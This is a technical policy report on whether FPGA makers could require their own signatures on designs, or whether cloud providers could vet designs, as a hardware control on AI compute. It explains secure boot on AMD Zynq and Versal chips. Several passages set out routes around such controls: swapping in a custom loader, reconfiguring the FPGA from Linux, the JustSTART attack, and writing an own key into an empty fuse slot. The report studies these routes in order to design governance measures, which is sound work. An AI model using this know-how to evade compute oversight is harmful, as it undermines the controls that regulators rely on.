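# Maker-Signed FPGA Designs and Cloud Vetting as Ways to Govern Computing

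## What is an FPGA, and why would anyone control what is loaded onto it?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that its owner can configure after it leaves the factory. The owner loads a file called a bitstream, which arranges the chip's logic into a particular circuit. Loading a different bitstream produces a different circuit on the same chip. Engineers choose FPGAs when an ordinary processor is too slow or wasteful for a task and they will not sell enough units to pay for a custom chip. *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (Kidd, Lee and Schneier, 2025), a study of the American FPGA supply chain, lists Javelin missiles, F-35 fighters, Nokia's 5G equipment, Volvo's EX90 and most of Microsoft's Azure data centres among the systems that use them.

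This flexibility raises a problem for AI governance. Most proposals for controlling AI through hardware build the control into AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. Someone who runs the same computation on an FPGA avoids that control. To close this gap, FPGA makers could impose a maker-signature requirement, under which the chip would accept a design, or the software that loads designs, only if the manufacturer had signed it. Alternatively, someone could inspect each design before it runs. Cloud companies that rent out FPGAs already inspect their customers' designs, a practice this report calls cloud vetting.

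### Inside the chip

Most of an FPGA's general-purpose logic consists of look-up tables. A look-up table is a tiny memory that holds one output bit for every combination of its inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, so the table stores eight bits, and the inputs select which bit to output.

The basic step of binary addition is adding three one-bit numbers. The total is between 0 and 3, so it needs two bits, a carry and a sum. An FPGA uses one look-up table to compute each bit.

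| A | B | C | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, A is 0 while B and C are 1. The total is two, which is 10 in binary, so the carry table stores a 1 in that position and the sum table stores a 0. From top to bottom, the carry table holds 00010111 and the sum table holds 01101001. The two tables are physically identical, and only the stored bits determine which one computes the carry and which the sum. Eight bits can form 256 patterns, one for each possible function of three inputs, so one small table can compute any of them. Today's large FPGAs mostly use six-input tables, which store 64 bits each. Each table has a register next to it, which stores one bit and updates on the tick of a clock.

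Building everything out of look-up tables would waste a lot of silicon. Circuits that use only the programmable logic are on average about 35 times larger and 4 times slower than the same circuits on a custom chip. FPGA makers therefore add fixed blocks for common work, mainly arithmetic blocks that multiply and add, and memory blocks that hold data close to where the circuit needs it. Designs that use these blocks heavily take up roughly nine times the area of a custom chip version.

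The blocks are joined by programmable wiring, made up of ready-made tracks and electronic switches that determine which tracks connect. Each switch is set by a memory cell, and a chip has millions of these cells. A bitstream is essentially the list of values for all of them, including the contents of the look-up tables. In the most common type of FPGA, the cells lose their contents when the power goes off, so the chip has to load its bitstream again at every start, and this repeated loading is what makes a check on the chip conceivable.

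### From source code to bitstream

A design begins as source code in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL, which describes circuits rather than sequences of instructions. A synthesis program translates the source into a netlist, which lists the circuit elements and the connections between them. A placement program then assigns each element to a specific block on the chip, and a routing program picks the tracks and switches that connect them. A timing check then establishes how fast the clock can run, and a final program converts the placed and routed netlist into a bitstream.

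Customers ordinarily run all these steps on their own computers, using software from the chip's maker, and the maker never sees the design. On Amazon's cloud service, customers instead stop after routing and submit a design checkpoint (DCP), AMD's file format for a placed and routed netlist. Amazon then generates the bitstream itself.

How much an inspector could learn depends on which of these stages they inspect. Source code usually has meaningful names and a visible structure. A netlist still shows what connects to what. A bitstream is a long run of settings in a format that makers mostly keep secret, and anyone who wants to read it must first reconstruct the netlist.

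### Hashes, signatures and fuses

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, such as 384 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The hash can therefore be used to identify the file, like a fingerprint.

In a public-key signature scheme, the signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file, but cannot use that key to sign another file. A chip can therefore check signatures without storing a secret. The public key it uses must be protected from replacement, however, because an attacker who substituted their own key could sign any file and the chip would accept it.

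One-time fuses, called eFUSEs, provide that certainty. Each is a bit on the chip that can be written once and never reset. A public key can be up to 4,096 bits long, so makers save space by providing fuses only for the key's hash. The key itself comes with the file, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. Whoever writes the fuses first determines whose signatures the chip will accept for the rest of its life. On current devices that is normally the customer, who wants to keep other people's designs off its products.

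A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved this exact file, but it doesn't show what the circuit does.

### Controls built into AI accelerators

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip that verifies or enforces compliance with rules about how the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several for the chips that train frontier AI models.

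Offline licensing is the strictest of them. The chip runs only while it holds a licence, a cryptographic key from a regulator that expires after a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version in which an expired licence leaves the chip with 1% of its performance. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key unique to it, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance, and several servers together narrow down the position. For workload reports, meters on the chip record a measure such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the readings. A developer can then prove how much computing a training run took without handing over the model or the data.

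The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) describes a more ambitious design, in which programs must pass through a separate secure processor before loading onto the accelerator. This resembles checking an FPGA design before it loads, though the memo deals with high-performance AI accelerators throughout. The think tank CNAS (2024) had the same focus, proposing a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips.

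Much of this is still only proposed. Ansari rates on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as needing further research, and repeats an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, with another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. But the groundwork exists. Nvidia's H100 accelerator leaves the factory with keys stored in its fuses, and its secure boot verifies signed firmware.

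There are good reasons to concentrate on accelerators. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs are hard to hide, chips are physical goods that a seller can withhold, and their performance can be measured. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. O'Gara and colleagues also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect almost nobody else.

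These schemes do not cover FPGAs because each is tied to a particular piece of silicon. An ordinary blank FPGA has no matrix engine to meter until someone loads one, and that person decides whether the circuit includes a meter or a licence check. The definition of hardware-enabled mechanisms does not exclude FPGAs, however. O'Gara and colleagues extend the term to network cards and switches, and note that some mechanisms might need no new hardware, only firmware that uses existing features such as secure boot.

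### A TPU-like design on a $300 board

In 2026, for example, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab loaded a circuit based on Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU) onto a board that costs about $300. The board carries an Artix-7, an inexpensive FPGA from Xilinx, now part of AMD. TPUs are Google's in-house accelerators, which it does not sell as chips, apart from a small edge version. To make the circuit, the lab took OpenTPU, a Python simulation of the first TPU that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara had published earlier, and translated it into a hardware description language.

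The design is built around a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-and-add units that pass partial results to their neighbours at each clock tick. An FPGA suits this design because it is also a regular grid of small units. AI coding agents wrote most of the code under a human's direction. The simulated hardware computed a matrix multiplication correctly after a few days, but getting the physical board to work was harder.

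The result was a tiny computer. On a test of 200 vectors, the board's output matched the reference. It ran about twice as fast as the Python simulator from end to end, and about four times as fast counting only the computation. This is a weak comparison, because Python simulates hardware slowly, and an ordinary processor with optimised software was well ahead of the board on small inputs. The board spent most of its time moving data over the USB cable, a bottleneck that plugging it directly into a server would avoid. The lab does not give the size of its array, but the chip roughly limits how large it could be. The largest Artix-7 has 740 arithmetic blocks, though a designer can make extra multipliers out of look-up tables. Google's first TPU had 65,536 multiply-and-add units.

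So the port shows that an accelerator-like circuit can exist on a chip with no accelerator controls, but not that anyone could train a frontier model this way. The lab itself recommends GPUs for training language models. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier developers use more than 100,000 H100s for a single system, and anyone trying to match that with FPGAs would incur the penalty in area and speed many times over. Most FPGAs are also made with older manufacturing processes, typically 16 to 28 nanometres according to Kidd and colleagues, compared with 3 nanometres for the leading edge in mid-2025.

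The case for caring about FPGAs has to rest on uses less demanding than frontier training, and one candidate is running finished models. Chatterjee (2026), in *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators*, calls FPGAs promising for accelerating large neural networks because of their low latency and parallelism, and Kidd and colleagues report that data centres already use them for both training and inference. Designing custom circuits used to require months of learning the vendor's tools, but the Harvard lab's experience suggests that coding agents are reducing that time. If accelerators ever carried strict licences, people would also have more reason to look for unlicensed chips. These reasons don't make FPGAs an urgent gap today, but they do make the question worth working out.

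### Two places to put a check

A signature check in the chip would happen when a design is loaded. The maker's public key, or its hash, would be stored in the chip's fuses, and the chip would not run a design without the maker's signature, no matter where the chip was or who owned it. Inspection happens earlier, when a person or a program examines the design itself for forbidden structures. Panoff's work on validating bitstreams for cloud FPGAs takes this second approach.

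Inspection determines which designs are acceptable, and signing can enforce that decision. If a maker signed whatever customers sent in, its signatures would only create a record of who had asked. An inspector who found a forbidden circuit could do little if the customer could load the file anyway. In the cloud, the provider owns the hardware and controls loading, so it can block a design without any special fuse. On a chip in the customer's own building, the chip itself has to enforce the inspector's decision, and a check for the maker's signature is the obvious candidate.

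No one appears to have published a proposal to require makers' signatures on FPGA designs for AI governance. None of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari drew from the literature of 2022 to 2026 is of this kind. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reviews earlier proposals for kill switches, workload reports, firmware licences, isolation inside GPUs and taps on network links, but nothing similar to signed FPGA designs. The idea combines the fuses and secure boot that FPGAs already have, the inspection that cloud companies already carry out, and the reasoning behind hardware-enabled mechanisms.

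The main attraction of maker-signed designs is that the hardware already exists. FPGA families such as AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ and Versal ship with fuses and signature checks, while metering and licensing circuits for accelerators would need new chips. The nearest working precedent is the signed firmware on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia wrote that firmware itself, but an FPGA maker would be signing a great many circuits written by its customers, who would keep many of them secret and revise them as often as they liked.

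The breadth of the rule is a more serious problem. Heim and colleagues advise leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of any such regime, because intrusive controls threaten privacy and concentrate power. Requiring a maker's signature on every FPGA design would instead cover missile guidance, phone networks and cars in order to catch an AI workload that few FPGAs will ever run. Kidd and colleagues also define a security risk as anything that lowers customers' confidence that an FPGA will do only what they expect. A signature requirement would reverse this current meaning of security, because its purpose is to make the chip reject designs that its own customer wants to load.

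Older chips and Chinese competition also limit the reach of such a rule. An FPGA model may stay in production for up to 25 years, and owners put old chips to new uses, so a requirement on new devices would leave a large stock of chips uncovered for a long time. Chinese makers, including Anlogic, Gowin and Pango, are expanding their own FPGA ranges with state support, starting at the low end. Pango is already Huawei's largest FPGA supplier.

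## How does an FPGA check a signature before it accepts a design?

AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ chips combine Arm processor cores and FPGA logic on one piece of silicon. The processor side starts first and later loads a design into the FPGA side. The checks follow the same order: unchangeable code checks a small program called the loader, which then checks the design. AMD calls the whole process secure boot.

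### Signing the boot image

At start-up, the chip loads everything from one file, the boot image, which is stored in memory outside the chip, such as an SD card. The image is divided into partitions. One holds the loader, known on Zynq as the first-stage boot loader (FSBL). Another holds the bitstream, and others hold Linux and supporting programs. The customer builds the image with AMD's Bootgen tool, which can sign each partition.

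According to Xilinx's *Use Secure Boot Features to Protect Your Design*, Bootgen computes a 384-bit hash of the partition with SHA-3/384, then signs the hash with RSA-4096. In RSA, the public key is a large number n and an exponent e, and the private key is another exponent d. The signer treats the hash as a number, raises it to the power d, divides by n and keeps the remainder as the signature. Anyone who raises the signature to the power e and divides by n gets the hash back as the remainder.

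For a small example, let n be 33, e be 3 and d be 7, and suppose that a file's hash is 4. The signature is the remainder when 4 to the power 7, or 16,384, is divided by 33, which is 16. To check it, the chip raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone altered the file so that its hash became 5, the old signature would still give 4, so the check would fail. In RSA-4096, n is 4,096 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out d from the public key.

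Zynq uses two key pairs. The primary private key signs the secondary public key, and the secondary private key signs the partitions. Bootgen puts both public keys and the signatures into a certificate attached to each partition.

This division lets the owner keep the primary private key locked away. AMD's *Verifying* (2023) describes an option for people who don't have that key, in which Bootgen builds the certificate from a secondary private key and an existing signature on the matching public key. The holder of the primary key can therefore authorise someone else to sign partitions without sharing the primary key.

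### What the boot ROM checks

A block of the chip called the Configuration Security Unit performs the first checks. It has a small processor of its own, built in triplicate so that a fault in one copy does no harm, along with hardware for SHA-3, RSA and AES encryption. It also has 128 kilobytes of read-only memory containing the boot ROM, the code that runs first and that nobody can change. With authentication switched on, the boot ROM works through the following steps, according to Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features*:

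1. It reads the primary public key (PPK) from the boot image. An attacker could have changed anything in that external memory, so the key proves nothing yet.
2. It hashes the key with SHA-3/384 and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they differ, the boot fails.
3. It reads the secondary public key and an ID number that belongs to it, copies them into memory on the chip, and uses the PPK to check the signature on them.
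4. It compares the ID number with a value in the fuses, to see whether the secondary key is still valid.
5. It uses the secondary key to check the signature on the loader, which by now is also in internal memory.
6. If the loader is encrypted, it decrypts it. Then it starts the loader.

An attacker who puts their own primary key in the image fails at step 2. One who keeps the genuine primary key but substitutes a secondary key fails at step 3, because only the primary private key can produce the required signature. One who alters the loader fails at step 5. Holding the loader in internal memory during the check also makes it harder to swap the loader after it has passed.

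The boot ROM does all this before the FPGA logic has been configured, and never examines the FPGA design at all.

### Where fixed hardware ends and replaceable software begins

In Xilinx's sample system, the boot ROM loads only the FSBL. The FSBL loads everything else, including the bitstream, and checks each signature with a library of AMD code. These checks compare keys, hashes and signatures much as the boot ROM does, but they run in ordinary software.

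That software can be replaced. Foundries.io, which provides Linux-based software for embedded devices, explains in *Secure Boot Sequence for Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Products* that it chose U-Boot's SPL, an open-source loader, over Xilinx's FSBL. The boot ROM checks the SPL's signature just as it would check the FSBL's. It cannot check whether the new loader verifies FPGA designs as carefully as the old one, so anyone who can sign a loader can sign one that loads designs without checking them.

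AMD's *Boot Time Security* (2024) says that on the older Zynq-7000 family, the stages after the boot ROM hands over control are "the responsibility of you, the developer". After a secure first stage, the developer may continue with or without security.

Customers who hold the keys have no reason to sign a loader that would let strangers load designs. Under a maker-signature requirement, however, the maker would have to control which loaders the chip accepts, and the approved loader would have to reject designs the maker had not signed.

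Other programs may also be able to change the FPGA design after the loader runs. Xilinx notes that both Linux and U-Boot, a program that usually starts the operating system, can load a signed or encrypted bitstream. A customer might start a machine with an approved loader and design, then replace the design later from Linux. To prevent this, the approved loader would have to block later changes, or every program that can configure the FPGA would have to check designs itself and be protected from alteration.

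This chain can have unintended gaps. For example, as of the 2019.1 release of AMD's tools, U-Boot did not check signatures when it loaded Linux. Xilinx worked around this by having the FSBL check Linux and place it in memory, so that U-Boot only had to jump to it.

### Key slots and revocation

A Zynq UltraScale+ chip has fuses for the hashes of two primary keys, PPK0 and PPK1, and the boot image specifies which one to use. Two other fuse settings, PPK0_INVLD and PPK1_INVLD, permanently revoke the corresponding key. If someone steals the first primary private key, the owner can revoke that key and switch to the second. The owner can do this only once, because there is no third key. If both keys were revoked and authentication were compulsory, the chip would have no key it could accept.

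Xilinx recommends writing valid hashes into both slots. An empty slot is a risk because the chip cannot verify who is entitled to fill it. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* (2022) warns that if a device's owner doesn't use authentication, an attacker could take over the feature, block the owner's software from loading, and demand a ransom. An empty slot would also let a maker write its own key before selling the chip.

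Fuses can't return to 0, but any bits of a written hash that are still 0 can later become 1, which would ruin the hash. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC User-Configurable PS eFUSE Parameters* (2021) lists a separate write lock for each key slot to prevent this. All the settings it lists are off by default and permanent once someone turns them on.

Owners are more likely to revoke secondary keys, and Zynq has two ways to do it. The standard way uses the ID number from step 4 above, which comes with the secondary key and must exactly match a 32-bit value stored in the chip's fuses. To revoke the key, the owner changes the stored value. In Xilinx's example, it goes from 0000000F to 0000001F in hexadecimal, which turns one more bit from 0 to 1. Bits can't turn back, so the owner can do this at most 32 times. A thief with the old secondary key can't give it the new ID, because the primary key signed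 the secondary key and its old ID together.

The enhanced method uses 256 other fuses, each of which revokes one secondary key. It works only for partitions that the boot ROM does not load, such as the bitstream. The boot ROM does not check these fuses, so the loader must, and a carelessly written loader could skip the check.

Neither method can withdraw approval from a single file. Suppose a maker signed 10,000 designs with one secondary key and later discovered that one of them was forbidden. Revoking the key would also invalidate the other 9,999, and the maker would have to sign them again with a new key. The maker could divide the designs among many secondary keys so that each revocation invalidated fewer of them, but 256 is still small compared with the number of designs a large manufacturer's customers produce. Revocation also takes effect only on chips where someone has written the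 relevant fuse, so a chip that stays offline would keep accepting the old key.

### Making authentication compulsory

A Zynq chip must check signatures only if its owner writes a separate fuse setting, RSA_EN, as well as writing a key's hash into the fuses. From then on, the boot ROM authenticates every loader against the hash in the fuses, and nobody can switch the requirement off.

Before that point, developers can use a test mode called boot header authentication, which they turn on by setting a two-bit field in the boot image's header to 3. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Boot Header Attribute Bits* (2021) specifies that the chip then authenticates the image with RSA but doesn't check the PPK's hash or the secondary key's ID. According to Xilinx, the chip also ignores revocation.

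In this mode the chip checks the signatures against the keys in the same file. This catches a damaged image or a signing mistake, and it uses no fuses, which is useful when a mistake in the fuses could ruin a board. It doesn't stop an attacker, who can insert their own keys and sign everything with them. AMD intends the mode for integration and testing before a product goes into use.

Writing RSA_EN permanently disables test mode. Otherwise, anyone preparing an image could bypass the fuses by setting the two bits in the image's header.

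### One chip with a key and one without

Suppose a customer has created primary key A and written both its hash, in the first slot, and RSA_EN to a Zynq UltraScale+ chip. Someone else has a primary key B. Both have used their keys properly, each with a secondary key that signs the loader and all other partitions.

An image signed with A passes because the hash of its primary key matches the one stored in the fuses, the secondary key has a valid signature from the primary key, the secondary key's ID is current, and the loader's signature is correct. The boot ROM then starts the loader, which checks the rest of the image.

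The signatures in the image signed with B are all valid, but the hash of B's primary key does not match the fuses, so the boot fails. B's owner could try copying A's public key into the image, since public keys are not secret. The hash would then match, but B's owner has no signature from A on the secondary key, so the boot would fail at the next step. An unsigned image also fails, because RSA_EN prevents a loader from starting without authentication.

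A chip with no fuses written, by contrast, starts the unsigned image normally. It also starts the loader from the A image and the B image without checking either one, because no fuse makes the boot ROM check them.

The loader determines what happens to the other signed partitions. AMD's *Boot Time Security* (2025) states that the FSBL can load them as if they were unsigned, but only if the developer changes a default build setting. With the test-mode bits set, the chip does check the signatures, and A and B both pass.

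| Boot image | Key A's hash and RSA_EN written | No fuses written |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with A | Starts | Loader starts unchecked; the rest depends on the loader's build setting |
| Signed with B | Fails when the boot ROM compares the key's hash | Same as for A |
| Unsigned | Fails because authentication is compulsory | Starts |
| Signed with B, test mode requested | Fails because RSA_EN disables test mode | Starts after a check against B's own key |

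If the customer wrote A's hash but forgot to set RSA_EN, the unsigned image would still start, because Zynq requires authentication only when RSA_EN is set.

An image might also contain a loader signed with A and an FPGA design signed with B. The boot ROM would accept the loader. AMD's standard procedure would reject the design, because the loader also compares the hash of the primary key with the value in the fuses, but a customised loader signed with A could load the design anyway. This mixed case matters most for AI governance, because the customer might be the one who wants to run the unapproved design.

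### How Versal differs

Versal is AMD's newer family of chips that combine processors and FPGA logic. Its boot chain is similar, with a boot ROM that checks a loader called the Platform Loader and Manager (PLM), but Versal also checks the boot ROM itself. According to AMD's *Secure Boot Flow* (2026), when the power comes on, hardware circuits put the test ports into a safe state and clear the registers. They then hash the boot ROM with SHA-3/384 and compare the result with a reference copy in the device. By default, a mismatch only produces an error record, and the boot continues until the PLM can handle the error. The owner can write fuses that make a mismatch stop the boot immediately.

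The boot ROM clears the working memory, checks the PLM and starts it. Versal offers two ways to do this check. The asymmetric hardware root of trust, as AMD calls it, uses public-key signatures, while the symmetric hardware root of trust relies on encryption with a secret key.

In the asymmetric mode, the boot ROM accepts signatures made with RSA-4096 or with ECDSA on the P-384 curve. ECDSA uses elliptic curves, which give good security with much shorter keys than RSA. According to AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* (2025), later partitions can also use the larger P-521 curve, because the PLM checks them and the boot ROM's limits don't apply. The PLM can save time by checking the signature on a list of hashes and then comparing each partition's hash with its entry, instead of checking a separate signature for every partition.

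Versal has room for three primary key hashes, and the owner may mix RSA and ECDSA keys. It needs no separate fuse like RSA_EN. AMD's *Asymmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (A-HWRoT) (Authentication Required)* (2021) says that writing even one bit in any of the three slots forces all software to pass authentication before loading. Someone who wrote A's hash to a Versal chip therefore could not leave it open to unsigned images by forgetting a second setting. As on Zynq, developers can use boot header authentication to test signatures before they write any key hash. AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* (2021) lists it as a mode that needs no hash in the fuses.

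The symmetric mode uses AES-256-GCM, an encryption method that also detects any change to the encrypted data. The owner encrypts the whole image except its header, and the chip accepts it only if it decrypts correctly with the key stored in the device. The header lacks this protection, so the chip takes security-critical settings from its fuses instead. The stored key is encrypted with a second key, which the chip derives from tiny manufacturing differences in its silicon.

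In this mode, the same AES key both creates and checks an image. A customer who knew the key could encrypt any design and the chip would accept it, so a maker that wanted to approve designs would have to keep the key from its customers. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the key in the chip can only check signatures. An owner can combine the two modes, and once a chip enters either mode, it can't go back to insecure boot.

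The most useful difference for controlling designs may be that the loader keeps working after boot. Xilinx's *Versal Platform Loader and Manager* describes the PLM as still managing errors and partial reconfiguration, which means replacing part of the FPGA circuit while the rest keeps running. An approved PLM could therefore check designs that arrive long after start-up, provided that no other program on the chip could reconfigure the FPGA logic without going through the PLM. But this loader is replaceable software, and the boot ROM checks only its signature.

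#### Hash-based signatures in Versal Gen 2

The second-generation Versal AI Edge and Versal Prime parts keep the three key slots. AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 and Versal Prime Series Gen 2* (2026) lists RSA-4096, ECDSA and a new option, Leighton-Micali signatures (LMS), which rely only on hash functions. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA, while no known quantum attack does comparable damage to a good hash function. This matters because a chip may stay in use for decades with the same key in its fuses. According to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Authentication Certification Header* (2026), Zynq UltraScale+ allows only RSA with 4,096-bit keys.

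LMS builds on one-time keys. The signer creates a set of random secrets and publishes a value computed from their hashes. To sign a file, the signer reveals information derived from the secrets that fits only that file. Signing a second file with the same secrets could give a forger enough information to sign a third, so the signer may use each set only once. LMS joins many one-time keys in a tree of hashes, and the single hash at the top serves as the public key. AMD also supports a version in which the top tree signs the roots of further trees, so one public key can cover many more files.

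The signer therefore has a limited number of signatures and must keep a reliable record of which one-time keys it has used. This is easy for a company that signs a few firmware updates a year. A maker that signed every revision of every customer's design would need a large supply of keys and would have to track them carefully, especially if several offices signed at once.

### FPGAs without a built-in processor

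Many FPGAs have no Arm cores and no separate loader. On AMD's UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs, fixed configuration circuits read and check the bitstream. Xilinx (2023) describes two methods for this check. AES-GCM uses a secret key on the chip, and RSA-2048 works whether or not the bitstream is encrypted.

With RSA, the bitstream file includes a public key and a signature, and the chip's fuses can hold one 384-bit hash of a public key. The chip loads the whole bitstream into its memory, uses the key and signature to calculate what the bitstream's hash should be, and compares this with the actual hash. If they match, the FPGA decrypts the bitstream if necessary and starts. If they don't, the chip locks its configuration port or loads a fallback design.

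A fuse called RSA_AUTH makes this check compulsory. Once the owner has written it, the FPGA rejects even Xilinx's own test bitstreams, so Xilinx won't accept the chip back as a faulty return. Xilinx evidently has no master key for loading a design through the normal route onto a chip that a customer has locked.

In one respect, these FPGAs suit a maker-signature requirement better than Zynq or Versal, because the fixed hardware checks the FPGA design directly, so there is no loader for the customer to replace. But the check can make configuration take up to three times as long, and the customer has to give up bitstream compression, partial reconfiguration and loading over PCIe, the usual connection between a server and its accelerator cards. Data-centre users would probably miss the last two most. Xilinx's list of fuses also includes no second key slot and no way to revoke the first key.

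Newer and competing products have similar features. Some recent low-cost AMD FPGAs use primary and secondary keys with a hash in the fuses, much like Zynq (*Spartan UltraScale+ Authentication Header*, 2026). Efinix, a smaller FPGA maker, lets customers sign bitstreams with their own RSA-4096 key (*Securing Bitstreams*).

Fixed hardware can also have faults, and these are harder to repair than faults in a loader. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (February 2024) disclosed an attack called JustSTART on devices that use RSA authentication but don't enforce encryption. The attack lets someone load any bitstream without causing an authentication error. An owner who wanted to run an unapproved design could presumably do the same.

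AMD's *Mitigation* (2024) recommends writing another fuse, which makes the chip accept only encrypted bitstreams. AMD adds that the encryption key needs no special handling if the design isn't confidential, so the protection does not seem to depend on keeping the key secret. A maker could write this fuse on new chips before selling them, but the attack would still work on chips that customers already have until someone wrote the fuse on each one.

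## Could the maker hold the key instead of the customer?

AMD sells Zynq and Versal chips with blank key fuses, and the customer decides whether to write a key into them. Under a maker-signature requirement, AMD would write its own key before the sale. That would be easy, but it would be harder to close every other way to load a design and to approve what a whole industry of designers wants to run.

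### Who writes the fuses today

A customer can set up secure boot without AMD's approval. Bootgen creates the key pairs on the customer's own computer, so AMD does not need to see the private key. According to AMD's *PPK Hash for eFUSE* (2020), the tool then saves the hash of the primary public key in a text file, ready to be programmed into the fuses.

The chip can then write its own fuses. AMD's *Programming BBRAM and eFUSEs Application Note (XAPP1319)* (2020) provides a method for Zynq UltraScale+, and Xilinx's *xilskey Library* has code for several families, including FPGAs without Arm cores. *Secure Boot on Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC*, a walkthrough from Foundries.io, recommends a provisioning tool that Xilinx shares only with customers who ask a support representative. The maker therefore has some control over who gets the most convenient tool, but not over which key they write with it.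 In the walkthrough, the customer also signs the FPGA bitstream with the same keys used for the loader.

Xilinx does put one secret of its own into these chips. In a presentation on industrial cybersecurity, Xilinx (2019) describes a "family key" that is identical in all Zynq UltraScale+ devices and known only to Xilinx, but its security guide tells customers to request the key by email. Customers use it to encrypt their own AES keys, so that a contract manufacturer can install those keys without reading them. The family key has no role in deciding which designs a chip accepts, and it would be a poor tool for that because anyone who obtained it could prepare files for every chip in the family.

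### What makers already sign

Altera, which Intel owned outright until 2025, comes closest to a maker-signature requirement. Its Stratix 10 and Agilex FPGAs contain a small processor called the Secure Device Manager, which controls configuration and runs only firmware that Altera has signed. But Altera's key does not control the customer's design, which the chip checks separately against a key whose hash the customer may write into the fuses. If the customer writes no hash, the chip accepts unsigned designs.

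Intel divided control similarly on accelerator cards such as the D5005. A controller on the card accepts updates to its own firmware and to the fixed part of the FPGA design only if Intel has signed them. The customer's accelerator circuit goes into the rest of the FPGA, which Intel's key does not control. The card's owner can install a key to restrict what loads there.

Lattice and Microchip offer services that put customers' keys into chips before the chips reach an assembly plant. Lattice's SupplyGuard delivers chips locked to one customer, so a contract manufacturer can load only that customer's designs. Microchip's Secure Production Programming Solution uses tamper-resistant key-storage machines to deliver keys and designs to a factory that the customer may not trust. Microchip also gives each chip a certificate that proves it is genuine. Both services use the design keys on the customer's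 behalf, and neither company reviews the circuit.

Once the chip is in use, the customer's keys still control changes to its FPGA design. Microchip's *Fabric and sNVM Update Protection Locks* describes a lock that blocks changes to the design until someone enters a passcode. If the customer has installed an encryption key, a new design must also be encrypted with it. Microchip's *Permanent Locks* describes settings that make a chip programmable only once.

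AMD's Alveo cards, which plug into servers, can also require signed designs. The check runs in driver software on the server, and the server's administrator installs the public key. A data-centre operator can use the check to keep unapproved circuits off its own cards, but an owner who controls the server can turn it off.

None of these makers uses its own key to decide which customer circuits may run. But Lattice's service shows that a maker can deliver chips with a key already in place, and the Altera and Intel examples show that customers will accept firmware they can't replace. Customers have accepted both arrangements because they protect customers and still let them choose which circuits to run.

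### The maker writes its own key before sale

The most direct arrangement uses the existing fuses. Before selling a Zynq UltraScale+ chip, AMD would write the hash of its own primary key into slot PPK0, set RSA_EN, and sign a loader that rejects unapproved FPGA designs.

This fails if AMD leaves the second slot open, because whoever builds the boot image selects the slot, by setting a field that AMD defines as 0 for PPK0 and 1 for PPK1. A customer who wanted to escape the requirement could take these steps:

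1. Create a new primary key pair with Bootgen and compute the public key's hash.
2. Run a program on the chip that writes this hash into the empty slot PPK1.
3. Build a boot image that selects PPK1, and sign the loader and the FPGA design with the new keys.
4. Restart the chip. The boot ROM compares the customer's key with the customer's own hash, finds a match and starts the loader.

AMD's key would still be in the first slot, but nothing would direct the boot ROM to use it. AMD's *Additional RSA Private/Public Key Pairs* (2025) shows customers how to do the first and third steps for a legitimate purpose, preparing a spare key. Its example selects slot 1 and signs every partition, including the FPGA design.

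The maker could stop the customer at the second step. The Foundries.io walkthrough notes that software can reach the fuse registers only from exception level 3, the most privileged mode of the Arm cores. On a locked chip, the customer would need a signed program that runs in that mode. Customers often have one, because an ordinary Zynq boot image includes firmware that stays in that mode while Linux runs. If AMD signed a customer's modified version without noticing code that writes fuses, the second slot would be lost. A debug port left open could also give the customer access.

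AMD could prevent this by filling both slots with its own keys and then setting both write locks, since locking the first slot does not protect the second. Revoking PPK1 would also keep the customer out, but it would leave AMD without a spare key. On Versal, AMD would have to fill or close three slots. Xilinx provides a Linux driver that lets users write Versal fuses from a running system.

The attack is an inference from AMD's separate descriptions of the image header, the fuses and the signing tools. Before relying on either the attack or the defence, a maker should check the boot ROM's behaviour against the chip's full Technical Reference Manual and test it on a real device, especially to find out whether a write lock protects an empty slot as well as a full one.

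Closing the slots would also make honest customers less secure. Today, a company that makes network equipment can write its own key and be sure that nobody else's designs will run on its products. If the chip trusted only AMD's key, it would accept any design that AMD had signed for anyone. An attacker could get AMD to sign a harmless-looking circuit, then load it onto the company's equipment even though the company had never seen it.

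### The maker and the customer both sign

Requiring two signatures would restore the customer's protection. The customer's signature would keep out strangers' designs, and the maker's would keep out forbidden ones.

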